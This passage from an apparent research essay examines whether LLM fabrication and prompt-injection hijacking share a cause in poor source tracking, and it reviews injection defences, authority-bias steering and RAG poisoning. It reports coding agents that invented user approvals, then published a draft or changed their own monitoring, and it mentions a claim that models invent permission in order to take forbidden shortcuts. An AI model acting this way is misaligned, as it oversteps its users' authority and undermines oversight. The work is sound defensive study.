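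An attacker could not add steps to this plan but could mislead the model that read the screen. If that model mistook an advertisement for a cookie banner, the agent would follow a branch of its own approved plan to the wrong website. Costa and colleagues describe a similar weakness in FIDES, where an email could cause the second model to return an empty summary. In both cases the attacker cannot give the agent new commands but can make it act on or pass along false information.

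### What these methods could do about invented facts

Hierarchy training teaches a model which instructions to follow, so it does not directly teach the model how to treat facts it recalls. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about as many TriviaQA questions correctly when trained with Wallace and colleagues' examples as when trained without them. That suggests the training left its knowledge intact, but the number of correct answers does not show how often the model made up answers to the other questions.

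Marking tokens by source could help with one kind of fabrication, in which a model later treats its own invention as something the user said. Wu and colleagues' method gives the model's output a separate mark, which might prevent this, but they trained and tested only single exchanges, so they did not measure it. The mark also wouldn't distinguish a birthday the model remembered from one it made up, since the model wrote both.

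Software labels could do more, but current rules can make them misleading. CaMeLoT labels text from the chat channel as untrusted and any value the planning model writes into its program as trusted. This makes sense as a defence against attackers, because the planning model has read no hostile text. But if the model invented an address for Bob, the software would label it trusted and the real address in the channel untrusted.

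Nikolaou and colleagues let developers change these rules. A developer could give a separate label to values that the model wrote and that do not appear in the user's request, and require a check before the agent uses them. Such a label could also show the nurse that a dose came from the model's weights rather than a guideline. The software would need a signal from inside the model to distinguish a recalled dose from a guessed one.

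## Whether the two failures share one cause

Researchers usually study fabrication and hijacking separately, but coding agents sometimes commit both errors at once by inventing a message from the user and then obeying it.

### Approvals that nobody gave

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered "Ha, no that was your message!" Another time, Claude asked whether it should repeat a search for cheap flights. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer and said it would check the missing routes by hand.

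Young also reports similar behaviour on the forum LessWrong, after leaving Claude Code in a loop to monitor training runs. Between checks, the agent wrote itself messages that began with the word "Human". Some asked for changes to the monitoring, and the agent made those changes. A Cursor user reports the same problem in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*.

An approval of this kind is a fabrication, because nothing in the conversation indicates that the user gave it. It also works like an injection without an attacker, because the agent gives its own text the user's authority.

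Dwyer rejects the comparison with hallucination and suspects that the software around the model labels the model's own messages as the user's. If so, the model read a false tag correctly, and source tracking failed before the model ran. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer adds that readers had seen similar errors in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The errors seemed to happen when a conversation neared the context limit. These reports make a fault in one program less likely. A labelling fault also wouldn't explain why the model wrote a user's line. Settling the question would require the raw token sequence with its role tags, but most of the reports show only screenshots.

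According to an undated release note, Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks to state that no human has said anything, so that the agent does not act on invented approvals. The change labels the source of the input, which is the kind of fix the thesis implies, but the note gives no figures on how well it works.

*XYEval* (2026) found the reverse error, in which agents present a user's idea as their own. When the prompt contained misleading advice, phrases such as "I think" became more than twice as common in the agents' reasoning. The wording is weak evidence that the agents had lost track of the source, because people also say "I think" about advice that has persuaded them. Still, a user could mistake such a reply for an independent check of the advice.

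### Notes from a "verified source"

Claiming a trustworthy origin can also change a model's answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed 45% to 88% of previously correct answers to the wrong one.

The claimed origin of a wrong answer affected how often mentioning it changed a model's answer. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a claim attributed to a verified source changed the most. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers.

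These notes did not correspond to any actual source. The models relied on a plain-text claim about where an answer came from, much as agents obeyed a planted command more often when the surrounding text attributed it to the user. However, the supplied text supported the wrong answers, so they were not strictly fabrications. Some models may also have taken the question to be about what the source said.

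#### Removing one kind of deference

Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a claim by the user, who said they were a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. For each cue, they subtracted the average activations without it from the average with it, which gave one direction for sources and another for users. The two directions were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

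They then removed one direction at a time from the activations. When two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. That is 44% when c is 0.90 and 14% when c is 0.99. If models simply deferred to any endorsement, each removal should therefore have weakened both kinds of deference. The table shows the change in the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

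| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer backed by a source | Wrong answer backed by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The small difference between the directions seems to account for much of the effect, though this is only Kumar and Chopra's interpretation. The separation is also incomplete. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

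A stricter test kept the claim the same and introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user. Shifting the activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two. But a verified expert has better credentials than an ordinary user, so the shift may have changed how expert the speaker seemed rather than who the speaker was.

The results offer the strong version some support, since a shared signal for endorsement appears to exist. A direction that Kumar and Chopra derived from the source notes also increased how often gpt-oss-20b gave in to a user who kept repeating a false claim, from 39% of dialogues to 91%. But neither the source nor the user in these experiments asked the models to do anything, so the results do not show whether accepting a stranger's claim and obeying a stranger's command share a mechanism.

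### False facts without a command

The fake council page contained a hidden request to tell the user that a subscription was free. Its maker could instead have hidden the sentence "The subscription is free". A model that ignored every command on a web page would be safe from the request but could still repeat the false sentence.

Kumar and Chopra cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds documents to the collection a retrieval system searches so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose. The documents don't have to contain an instruction to abandon the model's task.

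A model that repeats a false claim planted in a web page makes an error that falls between the two failures. It did not fabricate the claim, because a document supports it, and it did not follow an injected instruction. It may even cite the right page. In that case, it tracked the channel correctly but either trusted the page too much or missed that one line had a different author.

*Finetune-RAG* (2025) trained a model on prompts that each contained one correct and one misleading document. The model's factual accuracy improved, and its answers stayed as helpful and detailed as before. GPT-4o wrote the misleading documents, which the researchers warn may differ from real retrieval errors, so the model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's inventions.

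### Whether one remedy affects both failures

If the middle version is right, a model that learns to rank instructions by source should also fabricate less. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues measured whether it does in their main experiments on hierarchy training.

Researchers could test directly for a shared cause by running SimpleQA on a model before and after hierarchy training. They would have to check that the model did not merely refuse more often, as Guo and colleagues' model did when they left out the training tasks that penalise needless refusals.

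#### Using text without obeying it

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing both failures in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. They asked whether defences against injection also make models discard text that their task requires. Ordinary injection tests cannot show this, because a model that ignores a planted sentence scores the same as one that correctly treats it as data.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model had to list every university in a passage about Illinois and Iowa. The passage included a planted question, "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeyed the question would answer "California", one that treated it as data would add Stanford to the list, and one that ignored it would leave Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, which cover extraction, counting, translation and editing.

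The table shows results in percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. ASIDE is the method that rotates the embeddings of data. The other two named defences are SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer replies that follow the legitimate instruction, and DefensiveTokens. The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because a model can both translate a planted question and answer it.

| Version | Obeyed the question | Ignored it | Treated it as data |
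|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| With an added role embedding | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| With ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| With SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

Every defence made the model ignore more text. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the original model often obeyed the question and so had fewer chances to ignore it. With SecAlign, the model resisted commands more often and also correctly used the text as data more often.

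The role embedding and ASIDE results matter most to the thesis because these methods mark the source of every token. Both greatly reduced obedience, but the role embedding hardly improved the use of text as data, and ASIDE made it worse. In Qwen2.5 7B, both made it worse. This is some evidence against the idea that clearer marks help with everything that depends on source. However, the extra training these methods need may have caused some of the decline, and omitting text is a different error from inventing it.

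#### Training a model to keep the text

The opposite question is whether teaching a model to rely more on supplied text makes it more likely to follow commands in that text. Hermon and colleagues further trained the SecAlign model on counting, extraction and translation tasks to prefer replies that used a planted question as data. They ranked ignoring the question second and answering it last.

On 141 new cases, correct use rose from 73.8% to 83.0%, and the model answered no planted questions before or after the training. On editing, which the training had left out, correct use rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model answered two of 273 planted questions, down from three.

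So a model can rely more on supplied text without obeying it more. The result is too narrow to show that grounding training in general reduces obedience, because the SecAlign model already obeyed almost none of the questions, which left little room for improvement. The questions were also fixed and harmless. A fuller test would let attackers keep revising their commands against a model trained for factual accuracy, as in *Finetune-RAG*, or for better citations.

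### Comparing failure rates across models

If one weakness causes both failures, models that do badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. Hermon and colleagues found no such simple pattern for obeying and ignoring text. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which models avoided each error.

| Model | Did not obey planted text | Did not ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
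| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 96.5 |

Larger Claude models obeyed fewer planted commands but ignored more text. But in a second set of 252 cases, where the planted text arrived through a tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 obeyed none of the planted commands and also ignored less text than the two Llama models. A model can therefore do better on both measures, but these comparisons don't include fabrication.

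Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of Kumar and Chopra's eight models to resist the false notes, but when Edelman and colleagues disguised planted requests as messages from the user in AgentDojo, it followed them almost as often as genuine requests. If it were generally unable to recognise who is speaking, it should have failed both tests. However, a full imitation of a user's message is a much stronger attack than a one-line note, and one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

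Even a clear correlation between the two failures would be weak evidence of a shared cause unless researchers compared models of similar ability and measured fabrication on questions the models could decline to answer.

### Looking for a shared signal

The strong version predicts that the activations distinguishing reading from recall overlap with those distinguishing a user's words from a stranger's. Researchers have already studied several of these signals in 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Boer and colleagues trained probes to tell reading from recall, Minder and colleagues found the direction that controls how much the model relies on context versus memory, and Yu and colleagues found a direction that separates commands from data.

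Measuring the angle between these directions would be easy but not very informative, because in Kumar and Chopra's experiments, removing one of two nearly parallel directions had quite different effects from removing the other. To test whether the two failures share a cause, researchers would have to change one signal and measure both failures.

For example, researchers could steer a model towards memory along Minder and colleagues' direction while it reads a web page with a planted command, and count how often it obeys. They would also need to ask it about facts on the page. If it stopped obeying the command but could no longer report those facts, the steering would have made it ignore the page altogether. The strong version would gain more support if changing a signal for source made the model resist the command, still report the page accurately, and stop presenting its own guesses as remembered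 facts.

### Whether the remedies conflict

Grounding seems to require more trust in supplied text, and resisting injection seems to require less. If a model had only one setting for how much to rely on its context, improving one would harm the other. A setting high enough for the model to take the price from the council's page would also make it follow the planted request, and lowering the setting to prevent that would leave it to guess the price.

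Believing a source is different from obeying it. The council's page is good evidence about its prices but has no authority over the model. Kumar and Chopra similarly point out that an agent could ignore a document's orders and still accept its false account of the task.

A model with only one setting would have trouble with many ordinary requests. It couldn't take facts from an email while ignoring the email's instructions, or follow an installation guide the user had approved while doubting the guide's claim to be the fastest method.

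Some tasks involve using a text without having to believe or obey it. The student's essay about Confucius should influence a summary even though the teacher's assistant neither believes it nor takes orders from it. Hermon and colleagues give the example of a product review that contains an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A translator should translate that instruction, but a summary of all the reviews should not be determined by it.

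#### When the only choice is to keep or drop a sentence

Hermon and colleagues also work out what happens when a system can only keep or drop a suspicious sentence. Let α be the probability that the sentence is an attack, C_sec the cost of being hijacked and C_fid the cost of losing a harmless sentence. Dropping the sentence is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

A translation service and an agent that makes payments need different thresholds for dropping a sentence that may be an attack. For the translation service, losing a legitimate sentence might be nine times as bad as a hijacking, so it should drop a sentence only if the chance of an attack is above 90%. For the payment agent, a hijacking might be nine times as bad as losing a legitimate sentence, so its threshold is 10%. If the chance of an attack is 30%, the translation service should keep the sentence and the payment agent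 should drop it.

A system has a better option if it can take a sentence into account without obeying it. Models already seem to have some of this ability. When Hermon and colleagues let models reason more, the highest reasoning setting reduced obedience by 12.6 percentage points on average, while the share of text they ignored rose by only 0.9 points.

#### When believing amounts to obeying

The distinction gives less protection when the user has already authorised an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and a forged email says that the supplier has a new bank account. The email contains no command, but if the agent believes it, the agent will send the money to the attacker while carrying out the user's request.

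The agent has to consider who wrote the email before it relies on the account number. Better source tracking could therefore prevent this error, while training the agent to ignore commands in emails would not. But the agent would still need a rule for when an email is good enough evidence for a payment.

This suggests that the two failures may involve some of the same information but not entirely the same process. A model might first register who wrote a text, then separately determine how far to rely on its claims and how far to follow its instructions. Damage to the first step would affect both, while damage to either later step would affect only one, so the failures could share a cause in some cases but not others.

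### Other causes that could produce both failures

The two failures could also occur together for reasons that have little to do with source tracking.

#### Learned shortcuts

Edelman and colleagues regard role confusion as one case of a broader problem, in which models learn cues that work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Some fabrications also fit this explanation. A familiar name usually indicates that a model can answer, but it misled Claude 3.5 Haiku when Anthropic's researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy.

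The shortcut account predicts errors even when the source stays the same. In editing tasks, Hermon and colleagues found that moving a planted question from the start of a document to the middle reduced obedience by 33 percentage points on average, and reduced it in all 48 configurations they tested, even though the source was the same document. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in the same system message, models usually followed the first.

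Shortcuts could also cause models to track sources poorly, which would make the two explanations compatible. But models might use one shortcut to decide who is speaking and another to decide whether they know a fact. Correcting the first would then not fix the second, and the strong version would be wrong even though both failures arose in the same general way.

#### The pull towards plausible text

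Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, regardless of who would normally write the next part. Ye and colleagues recall that a model from 2020 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" Chat training teaches models to stop at the end of their own turn, but they may retain some tendency to continue past it.

A model's tendency to continue with likely text could explain invented approvals, even if the model makes no judgment about who is speaking. After an agent asks whether it should save its work, a likely next line is "Yes, please". Once that line is in the context, saving the work is the likely next step. The same tendency would lead a model to make up a date when someone asks for an unfamiliar person's birthday.

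If this is right, invented user messages should appear mostly where a reply from the user is due, and they should resemble what users normally say there, including refusals. A commenter on Young's post suggests instead that a model might invent permission so that it can take a forbidden shortcut and still appear obedient. That explanation predicts more approvals than refusals, especially when an approval would help the model finish its task.

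Dwyer's two cases support different conclusions, since the invented user approved publication in one and ended the search in the other. More anecdotes would not settle the matter either, because people are more likely to notice an invented message that does harm. Researchers would have to search complete logs and count both kinds of invented message.

The continuation account also has a weakness, because everything a language model writes, including its correct answers and refusals, is in some sense a likely continuation. The account is testable only if it specifies which continuations became likely through training.

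#### Rewards for answering and complying

Training can also reward a model for producing an answer and carrying out requests. If abstaining earns no credit, a model scores better on average by inventing an answer, because a guess is sometimes right. Similarly, a model whose training mostly rewarded compliance may act on any reasonable request, whoever made it.

If this account is right, changing the rewards should reduce both failures even if the model gets no better at naming its sources. The account fits Leong's finding that agents deleted files at a colleague's casual request, which is hard to explain with the source-tracking thesis.

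But rewards for compliance cannot explain all hijackings. Forged reasoning mostly stopped working when Ye and colleagues rewrote it in ordinary prose, although the harmful requests and the arguments for them stayed the same. A model that was simply eager to comply should have responded similarly to both versions.

#### Telling the explanations apart

A useful experiment would be to reward a model for declining questions it cannot answer, without teaching it anything about sources. If the model then obeyed fewer injected instructions but still carried out the user's own requests, the improvement would be hard to explain under the thesis that both failures come from poor source tracking. If it also carried out fewer of the user's requests, it would only have become more cautious.

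Another experiment would make the source of each piece of text clearer while keeping the rewards the same. The middle version predicts that this change would reduce both fabrications and hijackings. Researchers would have to test the model on attacks and questions unlike those in its training, because a model that had learned a new shortcut could improve on familiar examples and fail on unfamiliar ones.
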